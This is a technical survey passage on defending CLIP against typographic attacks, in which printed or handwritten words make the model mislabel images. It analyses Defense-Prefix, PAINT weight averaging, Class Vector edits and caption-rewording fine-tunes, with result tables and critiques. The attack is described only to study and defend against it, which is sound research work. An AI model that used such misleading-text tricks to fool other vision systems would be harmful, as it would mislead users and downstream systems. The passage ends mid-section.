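Azuma and Matsui, in a paper for a workshop at the 2023 International Conference on Computer Vision, add one learned token to the class prompt. They write it as [DP], for Defense-Prefix, and place it directly before the class name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog". The token is a vector with no spelling or dictionary meaning, so it isn't restricted to existing words as a hand-written prompt is. Training adjusts the vector's numbers until CLIP more often names the object despite an attack word.

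### One new entry in the vocabulary

CLIP's text encoder splits rare words into pieces, then looks up each word or piece in a table of learned vectors. In ViT-B/32, each vector has 512 numbers. Defense-Prefix adds one row to this table. The existing vectors and both encoders stay frozen, so training changes only the 512 numbers in the new row, in a model with about 150 million weights.

Defense-Prefix uses the same vector for every class, so training has to find one that works in front of any name, whether "dog" or "school bus". Users can then put the prefix before names that never appeared in training, such as aircraft models.

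Azuma and Matsui took the idea from image generation. Ruiz and colleagues had taught an image generator a unique identifier, so that "a [V] dog" meant one particular dog, which the generator could then draw in new scenes. Azuma and Matsui call this approach class-prefix learning.

Defense-Prefix differs from prompt learning, a more common technique that Zhou and colleagues introduced for CLIP with a method called CoOp. Prompt learning replaces every word of the template except the class name with learned vectors and trains them to raise accuracy on one recognition task. A user could try the learned template on a new list of names, so Azuma and Matsui's claim that it can't serve any other task is a little too strong, but the template does fix the wording of the whole prompt. A prefix leaves the rest of the prompt free, so Azuma and Matsui could use the same learned vector in "a centered satellite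 photo of a [DP] forest" for satellite images and "a photo of a [DP] beagle, a type of pet" for pets.

### The defence loss and the identity loss

The training photographs came from ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes. For each photograph, Azuma and Matsui made an attacked copy with a wrong class name printed on it. At each training step they picked one of 81 prompt templates at random, including "a sketch of a", "a blurry photo of the" and "the plastic", so that the prefix would not depend on one wording. CLIP then computed class probabilities with the formula given earlier, once with ordinary prompts and once with prefixed prompts.

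Let p(j) be the probability of class j with ordinary prompts, p_DP(j) the probability with prefixed prompts, and y the true class. The defence loss uses the attacked copy:

L0 = −log p_DP(y | attacked photo)

This is the standard cross-entropy loss for classification. It is zero when the prefixed prompts give the true class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

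The identity loss uses the clean photograph:

L1 = Σ_j p(j | clean photo) · log [ p(j | clean photo) / p_DP(j | clean photo) ]

The identity loss is meant to preserve the class names' original meanings. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between CLIP's predictions without and with the prefix, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It doesn't use the true label, so if undefended CLIP mistakes a clean photograph of a wolf for a husky, the loss is lowest when the prefixed prompts lead to the same mistake.

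The total loss is

L = L0 + λ·L1

and Azuma and Matsui set λ to 3.

Some invented numbers show how the two terms trade off. Suppose the classes are dog and bird, and the attacked copy of a dog photograph has "bird" printed on it. A prefix that changes nothing leaves the attacked copy at 20% dog, so L0 = −log 0.2 = 1.61 and L1 = 0. A second prefix raises the attacked copy to 80% dog, which lowers L0 to 0.22, but it also shifts the clean photograph from 90% dog to 70% dog, which raises L1 to 0.12. Its total is 0.22 + 3 × 0.12, or about 0.57. The second prefix therefore has the lower training loss, even though it makes CLIP less certain about the clean photograph.

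The vector started as random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. Training ran for 10 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 512 on one Nvidia V100 graphics card.

Training the prefix takes more computing than one might expect for 512 numbers, because it sits at the input of the text encoder. At each step, the training program has to run all 100 prefixed prompts through that encoder and trace the error back through every layer. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, needed about 4 hours on a much newer card, an Nvidia H200, to train a prefix for a ViT-B model and about 11 hours for the larger ViT-H. On a card with 24 gigabytes of memory, they couldn't train one for any model larger than ViT-L. After training, the prefix adds almost no computation when the model runs.

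### Accuracy with and without the prefix

On ViT-B/32, the prefix raised average accuracy on the ten synthetic attack sets from 34.59% to 44.20%, and average clean accuracy on the same collections fell from 61.55% to 60.91%. The table gives Azuma and Matsui's results for each collection, in per cent.

| Collection | Clean, CLIP | Clean, with prefix | Attacked, CLIP | Attacked, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
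| ImageNet | 62.02 | 62.48 | 39.10 | 49.83 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 88.64 | 89.28 | 63.97 | 79.54 |
| OxfordPets | 87.35 | 87.22 | 58.95 | 72.88 |
| StanfordCars | 58.72 | 57.47 | 21.02 | 28.64 |
| Flowers102 | 66.32 | 63.82 | 31.32 | 44.12 |
| Food101 | 84.14 | 83.65 | 56.27 | 67.79 |
| FGVCAircraft | 18.99 | 19.26 | 10.83 | 14.49 |
| DTD (textures) | 44.57 | 40.64 | 25.53 | 31.60 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 61.74 | 61.41 | 34.02 | 43.50 |
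| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.98 | 43.85 | 4.86 | 9.65 |
| Average | 61.55 | 60.91 | 34.59 | 44.20 |

The prefix raised accuracy under attack on every dataset, but on average it recovered only 9.6 of the 27 points CLIP had lost to the printed words, a little over a third. It did best on Caltech101, where it recovered 63% of the loss. On EuroSAT it recovered only 13%, and the defended model still did slightly worse than random guessing among the ten classes.

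Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly on average, but it rose on four datasets and fell by 2.5 points on flowers and 3.9 points on textures. The texture classes have names such as "striped", and the prompt is just the class name followed by "texture". A prefix trained in front of nouns like "dog" may work less well in front of an adjective, though nobody has tested this.

ImageNet was among the four that improved, possibly because the prefix was learned on 100 of its classes. Hufe and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a prefix for an OpenCLIP ViT-L model. Clean accuracy rose by 1.9 points on ImageNet-100 and fell by 3.4 points on aircraft, and they suspected that the prefix had learned features useful for classifying ImageNet-100 as well as for the defence. The evidence for this is weak, because *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic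 Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a change of −0.1 points on ImageNet-100 for a prefix on an OpenCLIP model of the same size.

On photographs of real labels, average accuracy across three sets rose from 46.82% to 64.52%, a gain of 17.7 points. Accuracy rose from 43.27% to 71.93% on Disentangling, from 50.00% to 63.64% on the PAINT photographs, and from 47.20% to 58.00% on RTA-100. The average weights the three sets equally, although RTA-100 is by far the largest. If every photograph counts equally, the gain is 13.4 points, and Disentangling accounts for much of the difference between the two gains.

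The RTA-100 result is the most reliable of the three. Its 10.8-point gain is about five standard errors, even if the two scores are treated as separate samples. The PAINT gain amounts to 15 photographs, or about two standard errors on the same basis. *QuISE* later reported a 13.0-point gain on SCAM's handwritten notes, which did not exist when Azuma and Matsui trained their prefix.

A prefix trained only on printed words helps against handwriting, which is encouraging. The method has little room to specialise in three fonts because it changes only what each class prompt matches.

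Azuma and Matsui illustrated that change with VQGAN+CLIP, a program that generates a picture by adjusting it until its CLIP embedding is close to that of a prompt. Prompts such as "peas", "corn" and "flower" produced pictures of these things with the words written in the scene. With the prefix, the pictures still showed the right things, but the lettering turned into nonsense strings. In the toy example's terms, the prefix seems to increase the prompts' weight on look relative to lettering. A few sample pictures are weak evidence, but they fit the gains in accuracy. The nonsense strings also suggest that the prompts still match the general appearance of writing, even if they no longer match the class name's spelling.

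### Changing one part at a time

Azuma and Matsui also trained variants of the prefix. The table below gives average accuracy in per cent on the ten clean collections, the ten synthetic attack sets and the three sets of real photographs.

| Variant | Clean | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 61.55 | 34.59 | 46.82 |
| Published version (one token before the class name, λ = 3) | 60.91 | 44.20 | 64.52 |
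| No identity loss | 55.43 | – | – |
| No defence loss | 61.72 | 35.19 | 51.16 |
| Prefix at the start of the sentence | 60.50 | 44.13 | 63.11 |
| Prefix at the end of the sentence | 61.09 | 37.82 | 55.69 |
| Two tokens | 59.57 | 43.41 | 60.41 |
| Three tokens | 47.30 | 34.23 | 48.07 |
| λ = 2.0 | 60.93 | 45.31 | 63.21 |
| λ = 2.5 | 61.75 | 44.73 | 62.73 |
| λ = 3.5 | 61.21 | 44.72 | 64.16 |
| λ = 4.0 | 61.37 | 44.82 | 64.71 |

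Without the identity loss, clean accuracy fell on all ten datasets, by 6.1 points on average and by almost 14 points on textures. Azuma and Matsui give only clean scores for this variant, so their results don't show whether the identity loss reduces robustness.

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* concludes that the prefix works best directly before the class name. There is good evidence that this position is better than the end of the sentence, where the gains under attack were about a third to a half as large. In CLIP's text encoder, each word's vector can draw only on the words before it, so a prefix at the end can't alter how the encoder processes the class name. This probably explains the difference. Placing the prefix at the start of the sentence worked almost as well as placing it directly before the class name, scoring 0.07 points lower on synthetic attacks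 and 1.4 points lower on real ones. The 1.4-point gap is smaller than the sampling error of the three photograph sets.

With three tokens, accuracy on clean pictures collapsed to 47.30% and accuracy on synthetic attacks fell slightly below that of undefended CLIP. This is odd, because more tokens give the optimiser more freedom, and prompt learning trains several vectors at once without such a collapse. The most likely cause is a training run that went wrong, perhaps because the learning rate suited a single token. The table therefore doesn't show that one token is the most that can help, and a better-trained prefix of two or three tokens might beat the published one.

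### A control that should have changed nothing

The variant without a defence loss was trained without attacked pictures, only to reproduce CLIP's own predictions on clean photographs. A vector with no effect would have done that perfectly. Azuma and Matsui describe the variant's scores as similar to those of the original CLIP, which is true for clean pictures (0.2 points higher) and synthetic attacks (0.6 points higher). On photographs of real attacks, however, accuracy rose by 4.3 points, a quarter of the full method's gain.

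The difference may be due to chance. Its standard error is about 3 points if the two scores are treated as separate samples, and a tighter estimate would require per-image results.

An unfamiliar token before "mouse" could make the prompt match the isolated written word slightly less well without weakening its match with the animal. The identity loss does little to prevent this, because it constrains the prompts only on ordinary photographs, most of which contain little writing. Such a slight weakening would change the answer only in close cases. These may be more common among the real photographs than the synthetic ones, because handwritten words were weaker attacks than printed ones on SCAM.

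If the 4.3-point gain is genuine, training on attacked pictures contributed about 13.4 of the 17.7 points gained on real photographs, and the rest came from having an extra token in the prompt. Testing this would take little compute: put an untrained random vector, or an ordinary adjective such as "real", in the same position. The published ablations include neither. If an ordinary adjective also gained 4 points, users could get part of the benefit without training.

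### The choice of λ

Azuma and Matsui set λ "empirically" and report results for different values on the same test sets they use for their main results. They don't mention a separate validation set. Choosing a setting by its test score makes the final score higher than it would be on new images, because the choice partly fits chance features of the test set.

The effect is probably small here. Of the five values of λ tested, the chosen value of 3 has the lowest accuracy on clean images and synthetic attacks, and the second-highest on real photographs. A value of 4 scored higher on all three, so anyone choosing by test scores would have picked 4. The best and worst values of λ differ by 1.1 points on synthetic attacks and 2.0 points on real ones, far less than the gains over undefended CLIP.

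The same trials are more useful for judging how much results vary between training runs. As λ increased, clean accuracy moved up and down between 60.91% and 61.75%, although it should rise steadily because a higher λ puts more weight on preserving clean predictions. At λ = 2.5 it was above the 61.55% of undefended CLIP. The reported 0.64-point drop in clean accuracy is therefore within the variation that a small change of settings produces. Liu and colleagues reported an average change of −0.1 points on ImageNet-100 across five OpenCLIP models, which also suggests that the prefix only slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary objects.

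### Transfer to an object detector

A detector has to find the objects in a picture as well as name them. RegionCLIP proposes boxes that may contain an object, computes an embedding for each box, and compares each embedding with the prompts for all the categories. Its image encoder is a version of CLIP's fine-tuned for regions of a picture.

Azuma and Matsui put a learned prefix before the category names and changed nothing else in the RegionCLIP detector. They had trained this prefix with RN50x4, the original convolutional CLIP model from which RegionCLIP was fine-tuned, so the transfer required no training on RegionCLIP or on detection data. They couldn't reuse the prefix for ViT-B/32, because each prefix is specific to the CLIP model with which it was learned. A defence that fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder would have to be repeated on the detector's own encoder.

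The test images came from COCO and LVIS, two standard object-detection datasets, of which LVIS has many more categories. Azuma and Matsui printed text inside the box around each object, at no more than 80% of its width. In one example, RegionCLIP labelled a car as a handbag, and adding the prefix corrected the label.

The detector ran in two settings. In the easier one, it received the true box around every object and only had to name the contents. In the harder one, it also had to propose the boxes. The scores are average precision, which combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. For COCO the measure is AP50, where a box counts as a match if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

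| Boxes | Collection | Clean, RegionCLIP | Clean, with prefix | Attacked, RegionCLIP | Attacked, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | COCO | 65.5 | 65.6 | 25.0 | 41.0 |
| True | LVIS | 50.2 | 49.9 | 31.9 | 38.1 |
| Proposed | COCO | 29.6 | 29.6 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Proposed | LVIS | 11.1 | 11.3 | 5.17 | 6.25 |

The prefix had almost no effect on clean images and improved all four scores under attack. With true boxes on COCO, it recovered 40% of the score lost to the attack. With proposed boxes, which detectors use in practice, it recovered only 18% on each dataset. The prefix can improve only the naming step. If the detector draws its box around the printed word instead of the whole object, the box's embedding may contain little besides the word, and changing the prompt can't recover the object. Azuma and Matsui didn't examine the proposed boxes, so this explanation is a guess.

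These results show that the prefix can work in a system whose image encoder has changed since the prefix was trained. They don't measure whether the prefix protects a detector against handwritten labels, because software added the text to all the attacked pictures.

### Systems without class names

Defense-Prefix requires a class name and CLIP's text encoder, and many systems built on CLIP have neither. A chatbot such as LLaVA doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so there is no class prompt to change. For this reason, *QuISE* leaves Defense-Prefix out of its tests on TextVQA and ST-VQA, two collections of open-ended questions about text in photographs. Defense-Prefix also can't protect the linear probe that OpenAI's researchers attacked with the word "trash", because the probe classifies image features without prompts.

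It is less clear where the prefix should go in free-text search. Someone who searches a picture archive for "two people arguing beside a red car" could put it before "car", before every noun, or nowhere. All 81 training templates have one slot for a class name, and Azuma and Matsui did not test longer descriptions.

Defense-Prefix can shift similarity scores, which matters for systems that compare one score with a fixed threshold. Both losses depend only on the class probabilities, which stay the same when every class's similarity changes by the same amount, so training does not keep the scores at their original level. The household robot that Iranmanesh and Liu studied accepted an object when its score passed 0.28, and its owner would have to find a new threshold for prefixed prompts.

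The prefix can be combined with a defence that changes the image embedding, which is useful because no change of prompt can restore what the embedding has lost. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) paired the prefix with a method that suppresses text-related features in the image encoder's last layer. The combination scored 88% on Disentangling, against 83% for the prefix alone, but showed no improvement on RTA-100 and gained only one point on the PAINT photographs.

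Because both encoders stay frozen, a user who wants CLIP to read text in images can leave out the prefix and get the original model's results. The same stored image embeddings work with both kinds of prompt. An archive could use prefixed prompts to find pictures of bakeries and ordinary prompts to find signs that say "bakery". This is an inference from the design, because Azuma and Matsui did not measure reading ability with or without the prefix. Hufe and colleagues ran a word-recognition test, but only on their own defence, which switches off attention heads in the image encoder.

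Someone still has to decide which prompts suit each query, because the query alone can be ambiguous. A person searching for "exit" may want doors or the signs above them.

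## Fine-tuning on images with misleading text, and averaging the weights

Defense-Prefix changes only the prompts, so the attack word still distorts the image embedding. Fine-tuning changes the image encoder itself by training it on new examples. The usual method against typographic attacks is to print wrong class names on photographs, keep the real subject as the label, and train until CLIP names the subject. This can damage the model's other abilities, because every image passes through the same weights. PAINT limits the damage by averaging the new weights with the original ones.

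### Why fine-tuning causes forgetting

For a photograph of a beach with the word "kitchen" printed on it, the training loss is −log p(beach | attacked photo), the same cross-entropy loss that Defense-Prefix uses on attacked pictures. Here, though, training adjusts the image encoder, so the photo's embedding moves towards the "beach" prompt and away from the "kitchen" prompt. The printed word never names the right class, so the loss falls when writing has less influence on the embedding.

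Ilharco and colleagues keep the text encoder frozen during this training. They compute one prompt embedding per class at the start and use these embeddings as a fixed classifier. In their tests on three datasets, freezing the classifier had a negligible effect on accuracy. Users can still enter any class names afterwards, because the model has no new layer tied to the training classes.

The loss measures only mistakes on the training classes, so it doesn't penalize a change to the weights that improves the recognition of beaches but moves pictures of tractors, which aren't in the training set, away from the "tractor" prompt. Researchers call the resulting drop in accuracy catastrophic forgetting. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on German traffic signs, its accuracy on the signs rose from 32.4% to 98.5%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.4% to 39.1%. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100,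 a set of very small pictures in 100 classes, fell from 65.1% to 18.8%.

### Printed words are not invisible noise

"Adversarial fine-tuning" of CLIP usually refers to a different defence, against changes to the pixels that people can hardly see. *QT-AFT*, a released set of CLIP encoders, is an example. Its training allows noise of up to 4/255 per pixel, so a brightness value between 0 and 255 can change by at most 4. In general, this kind of training minimises the worst loss that such noise can cause:

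min over θ of [ max over |δ| ≤ 4/255 of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is the picture, y its label, δ the noise and θ the encoder's weights. A white letter on a dark background can change a pixel by more than 200 levels, far outside this limit, so robustness to the noise doesn't imply robustness to the letter.

Noise training searches for a harmful δ for each picture, whereas PAINT's training images have a random word in a random place. PAINT therefore doesn't train against an attacker who searches for unusually effective words, as OpenAI's researchers did when they found "trash".

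### Averaging the old and new weights

PAINT fine-tunes the encoder and then mixes each of its weights with the original:

θ = (1 − α) θ_original + α θ_finetuned

The mixing coefficient α runs from 0, which gives the original model, to 1, which gives the fully fine-tuned one. Ilharco and colleagues try different values and normally keep the one with the best average accuracy on two held-out sets of images, one from the task they want to improve and one from a task that CLIP already does well, usually ImageNet. The mixed model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed.

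The traffic signs show how the trade-off works. The table gives accuracy in per cent after fine-tuning on the signs.

| α | ViT-B/32: signs | ViT-B/32: ImageNet | ViT-B/32: CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/14: signs | ViT-L/14: ImageNet | ViT-L/14: CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.4 | 63.4 | 65.1 | 50.6 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| 0.25 | 78.5 | 62.8 | 65.3 | 89.6 | 75.5 | 78.0 |
| 0.50 | 96.8 | 60.0 | 54.6 | 98.4 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
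| 0.75 | 98.4 | 53.3 | 35.6 | 99.2 | 74.6 | 62.3 |
| 1 | 98.5 | 39.1 | 18.8 | 99.3 | 73.1 | 46.5 |

As α increases, most of the gain on the signs comes before most of the loss on ImageNet. For ViT-B/32, α = 0.25 raises accuracy on the signs by 46 points and lowers ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. Going from 0.75 to 1 adds 0.1 points on the signs and lowers ImageNet accuracy by another 14 points.

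It isn't obvious that an average of two neural networks should work at all, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Earlier researchers had found that it often does when the two networks share part of their training. Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, build on a related finding called cross-task linearity. If f(x; θ) is the embedding of picture x by an encoder with weights θ, then approximately

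f(x; (1 − α) θ_original + α θ_finetuned) ≈ (1 − α) f(x; θ_original) + α f(x; θ_finetuned)

Averaging the weights roughly averages the embeddings. The invented dog photographs from the section on hand-written prompts illustrate how this would affect an attack. With the ordinary prompts, CLIP labels a photo "dog" when the "mouse" lettering in the embedding is less than 1.14 times the dog look. For Photo A, the original encoder gives 0.6 dog look and 0.8 lettering. If the fine-tuned encoder gives 0.96 and 0.28, the label switches to "dog" once α passes about 0.13. Photo B starts at 0.30 and 0.954. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.8 and 0.6, the label doesn't switch until α reaches about two-thirds. Accuracy under attack would then rise gradually with α, as more pictures switch.

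A developer can also limit forgetting by stopping the training early, using a smaller learning rate, or adding a penalty for moving away from the original weights. Ilharco and colleagues found that averaging gave about the same range of trade-offs as these techniques. Trying another α takes no further training, whereas each of the alternatives requires a new run. Elastic weight consolidation, which puts a stronger penalty on changing the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, did slightly better than averaging on handwritten digits and satellite images, but worse on SUN397, a collection of scenes. Training a new CLIP with the extra data included also works well, but for ViT-L/14 it would take about 10,000 times as much computing as PAINT.

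Averaging helps most when a developer makes several repairs one after another, since the forgetting can build up. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on nine tasks in turn and scored it by the mean of its ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the nine tasks. The final score was 4.6 points below the original model's without averaging, and 11 points above it with averaging after each task. Training on all nine tasks at once did better still, which suggests that developers who want other improvements as well as protection against attack words should combine the training data where possible.

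### Why larger models are easier to patch

Ilharco and colleagues measured how much accuracy a user gives up by having one mixed model instead of two specialised ones. Let S(α) be the accuracy on ImageNet and P(α) the accuracy on the new task. The measure is

½ [max S(α) + max P(α)] − ½ max [S(α) + P(α)]

The first half of the measure uses the best α for each task, and the second uses a single α for all of them. For the traffic signs, the measure is 2.6 points with ViT-B/32 and about 0.5 with ViT-L/14. The same pattern held on average over the nine tasks. PAINT also worked less well on convolutional networks than on vision transformers of similar size, but it again improved with model size.

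Larger models may be easier to patch because fine-tuning changes them less. In the larger models, the weights before and after fine-tuning pointed in more similar directions, and so did the features. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the models also differed in patch size and in performance before fine-tuning.

ImageNet accuracy can fail to reflect much of the forgetting. For ViT-L/14 and the traffic signs, average accuracy on the signs and ImageNet is highest at an α of about 0.6, where the model has lost only 0.4 points on ImageNet but 8.6 on CIFAR-100. Ilharco and colleagues report that choosing α with a different familiar task made little difference to the results on average, so the signs may be an unusually bad case. Still, a user who cares about a particular kind of picture should test the model on such pictures.

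### The experiment on misleading words

To defend CLIP against typographic attacks, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on SUN397, which has 17,865 training photographs of 397 kinds of places. They printed a wrong place name on each photograph, chosen from the other 396. With their standard settings, training took 2,000 steps of 128 pictures, or about 14 passes through the collection. The learning rate rose to 0.00001 over the first 200 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. They used the AdamW optimiser with a weight decay of 0.1.

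They then tested mixtures of the original and fine-tuned weights on attacked SUN397 pictures and on their 110 photographs of objects with handwritten notes. None of the objects or attack words in the photographs were among the 397 place names. For each photograph, the model chose between the object and the word on the note.

PAINT raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on the 110 photographs by 41 points, or about 45 photographs, and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. The standard error of the difference is about 6 points even if the two scores are treated as separate samples, so chance can't explain the gain. Westerhoff and colleagues later measured the undefended model's accuracy on these photographs at 40%. Adding the gain would put the patched model at around 81%, so it would still choose the written word in roughly one photograph in five.

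Ilharco and colleagues plotted the results for different values of α for three models. The larger models scored lower before patching but gained more from it, perhaps only because they had more room to improve. Following their usual rule, they chose α using ImageNet and the synthetic pictures, so the 110 photographs should have had no influence on the choice. This makes the result more trustworthy than if they had picked the α that scored best on the photographs.

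The traffic-sign result makes the ImageNet loss less reassuring. The closest task with published figures is SUN397 without the printed words. For ViT-L/14, the average of SUN397 and ImageNet accuracy is highest at α = 0.7, where the model has lost 0.5 points on ImageNet and 3.0 on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning on SUN397 with the printed words may well cause a similar loss that ImageNet accuracy doesn't reveal.

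### From printed words to handwriting

The training images differ from photographs of real attacks. Their text is set in Courier, Helvetica or Times and lies flat across the scene, unrelated to anything in it. A real note has uneven pen strokes on a paper background and may be tilted, shaded or partly out of focus. The photographs of real attacks also show single objects close up, whereas SUN397 shows whole places.

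Fine-tuning could lower the loss on the synthetic pictures by making the encoder less sensitive to words in general, or by teaching it to recognise and discount only the sharp, outlined lettering. The second would not help against handwritten text. The 41-point gain shows that a good part of what the model learned was general. It doesn't show how much of the benefit was lost in the transfer to handwriting, because the objects and the number of possible answers changed along with the lettering.

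Training on related images doesn't always improve accuracy. When Ilharco and colleagues patched ViT-L/14 on half of the classes in a satellite image dataset, its accuracy on the other half rose by 7.3 points. But patching it on the whole dataset lowered its accuracy on a second satellite image dataset by 1.3 points.

On SCAM, printed words fooled undefended models more often than the same words in handwriting. Synthetic training therefore probably prepares the encoder for a stronger attack than the handwriting it will meet, which should make the transfer easier. But all the PAINT photographs use notes, so success on them is weak evidence that the defence works on packaging, engraved lettering or painted signs.

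### Editing a classifier with a few pictures

PAINT needs thousands of training pictures. Kim and Do tried to repair a classifier with only a few, using what they call Class Vectors. A Class Vector is the change in a class's average embedding between an earlier and a later version of the encoder:

κ_c = mean of f(x; θ_later) − mean of f(x; θ_earlier), over pictures x of class c

For typographic attacks, they compute one vector from pictures of an object with text on it and another from clean pictures of the same object. The edit is

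z = λ (κ_text+object − κ_object), with λ = −1.5

The earlier encoder in this experiment is untrained. If its average embedding is nearly the same with and without the text, its terms cancel, and the edit subtracts one and a half times the average shift that the text causes in the trained encoder's embeddings.

Kim and Do apply the edit in two ways. One adds z to the finished embedding and needs no training, but it acts only on pictures whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the class average. The other trains a small part of the encoder so that it produces embeddings already shifted by z. The test used six ImageNet classes with 15 pictures each, and the training version used four reference pictures. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

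| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, clean pictures | 75.0 | 100 | 100 |
| No defence, attacked pictures | 48.9 | 76.7 | 38.9 |
| Retraining on the correct labels | 80.0 | 66.7 | 98.8 |
| Matching each attacked picture to clean ones (DirMatch) | 97.7 | 91.1 | 87.8 |
| Random vector of the same length | 41.1 | 74.4 | 33.3 |
| Class Vectors, added to the embedding | 88.9 | 98.9 | 93.3 |
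| Class Vectors, trained into the weights | 98.9 | 99.0 | 93.3 |

The random vector didn't help, so the direction of the edit matters. Kim and Do also varied the number of available pictures. Class Vectors did better than retraining when less than 30% of the pictures were available, and retraining caught up beyond about 35%. Their summary that the edited models match or exceed clean accuracy is too generous, because ViT-L/14 ended 6.7 points below it and did better with retraining.

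The test is too small to support much more than this. The six classes have only 90 pictures in total, so each picture counts for 1.1 points, and the trained version's lead over DirMatch on ViT-B/16 is about one picture. Even 90 overstates the evidence, because Kim and Do made the 15 pictures in each class by altering existing images (augmentation). For retraining on ViT-B/32, they report a mean of 66.7% and a standard deviation of 47.1 points across the classes. That is possible only if four classes scored 100% and two scored 0%, so the pictures within a class behaved like copies of one another.

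The attack also seems to have been narrow. The examples in the paper make the model answer "iPod", and Kim and Do describe the edit as removing what the model learned about iPods. An edit based on one word may do little against attacks that use other words.

The edit seems to do more than remove the effect of the text. On ViT-B/16, the trained version scored 98.9% on attacked images, while the original model scored only 75.0% on clean ones, and removing the text perfectly should restore at most the clean score. The edit probably also pulls the embeddings towards the six classes, which would help on this test but could hurt in a classifier with many more classes. Kim and Do checked the effect on other classes when they used Class Vectors to make a model forget a class, but the typographic scores cover only the six.

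### Later fine-tunes

Liu and colleagues observe that more recent research has moved towards defences that need no training. One released fine-tune, *CLIP-GmP-Reword-ViT-L-14* by the developer zer0int, comes with scores on the standard attack sets. It was trained with changed captions instead of changed pictures. A text-recognition program finds the words in each training picture, and a language model rewrites the caption to leave them out. Matching written words to the caption then no longer lowers the contrastive loss. This removes the incentive that Lin and colleagues found in web captions, without adding any attack words.

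The new model is a successor to zer0int's earlier fine-tune of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, GmP-CLIP. The table gives the developer's own scores in per cent.

| Test | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | GmP-CLIP | Reworded captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100, attacked | 43.1 | 60.2 | 78.1 |
| SCAM, handwritten words | 41.9 | 65.2 | 74.7 |
| SynthSCAM, printed words | 32.3 | 61.4 | 72.6 |
| NoSCAM, writing covered | 99.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
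| ImageNet, linear probe | 72.4 | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 32.7 | 47.9 | 40.4 |

SCAM has over 1,000 photographs, so the 33-point gain on it is far larger than sampling error. About 23 of those points had already appeared in GmP-CLIP. zer0int says that model was trained on about 40,000 captioned pictures and doesn't mention reworded captions. Some of the protection may therefore come from further training on descriptive captions, whatever their wording. A fair test of the rewording would require training two models on the same pictures, one with the original captions and one with the reworded captions.

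The zero-shot ImageNet scores can't be used to judge how much accuracy the model lost in fine-tuning. OpenAI's model scored 32.7% in the developer's test, but Ilharco and colleagues measured 75.5% for the same model, so something in the developer's test, perhaps the prompts or the class names, must have been different. The linear probe suggests a loss of 0.8 points. Nobody else appears to have checked these scores, and this kind of training easily goes wrong. In zer0int's other experiments, the better fine-tunes made without the GmP technique scored only about 50% to 70% on a test of ordinary objects, where OpenAI's model scored about 84%.

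Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter would take less compute. This method freezes the original weights and adds to them the product of two small trained matrices. The closest evidence comes from font recognition in chatbots, not from a defence of CLIP. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) used such an adapter to teach Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures, to name the font of a piece of text. Accuracy on an easy test rose from 14.0% to 22.7%, but when the text's content conflicted with its font, every fine-tuned model stayed at 6.7%, the level of random guessing. The paper suggests training on conflicting examples, as PAINT does with objects and words. This supports PAINT only indirectly, because naming fonts is a different task and the paper didn't try the remedy.

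In all these fine-tuned models, training fixes how strongly text in an image affects the embedding. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes a written instruction along with the picture, so the user can decide this each time they encode a picture. The researchers placed a sticker with a wrong class name in the middle of ImageNet pictures. Adding the instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?" raised accuracy, and a different instruction made the same encoder read the text instead. But because the embedding depends on the instruction, the owner of a picture archive would have to store a separate embedding of each picture for each kind of search.

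## Fine-tuning by preference: the object label over the written word

An attacked training picture has two obvious captions, one for the object and one for the printed word. Ordinary fine-tuning mainly trains CLIP towards the right caption. Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization*, also train it away from a specific wrong one. For a picture of dumplings with "clam chowder" printed on it, training favours "a photo of a dumpling" over "a photo of a clam chowder". The team presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025.

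### From chatbot answers to captions

The method comes from chatbot training, where people compare two answers to the same question and developers make the preferred answer more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Afzali and colleagues use three newer methods that skip the reward model and adjust the probabilities directly.

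Preference fine-tuning treats CLIP's softmax formula as a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here, an action is choosing a caption for a picture. This doesn't change CLIP itself, but it allows CLIP to be trained with the losses used for chatbots. Nobody has to rate captions, because the software that prints the word on the picture already has the correct caption.

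All three methods compare the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rewards the model for widening the gap between the preferred and dispreferred captions, with less to gain as the gap grows.
- Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a target for how much the gap should widen and penalises both undershooting and overshooting. Its inventors wanted to reduce DPO's tendency to overfit.
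- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) labels each caption as desirable or undesirable by itself, so it doesn't need pairs. It rewards the model for making desirable captions more probable than the frozen copy does, and undesirable ones less probable.

### How far the embedding has moved

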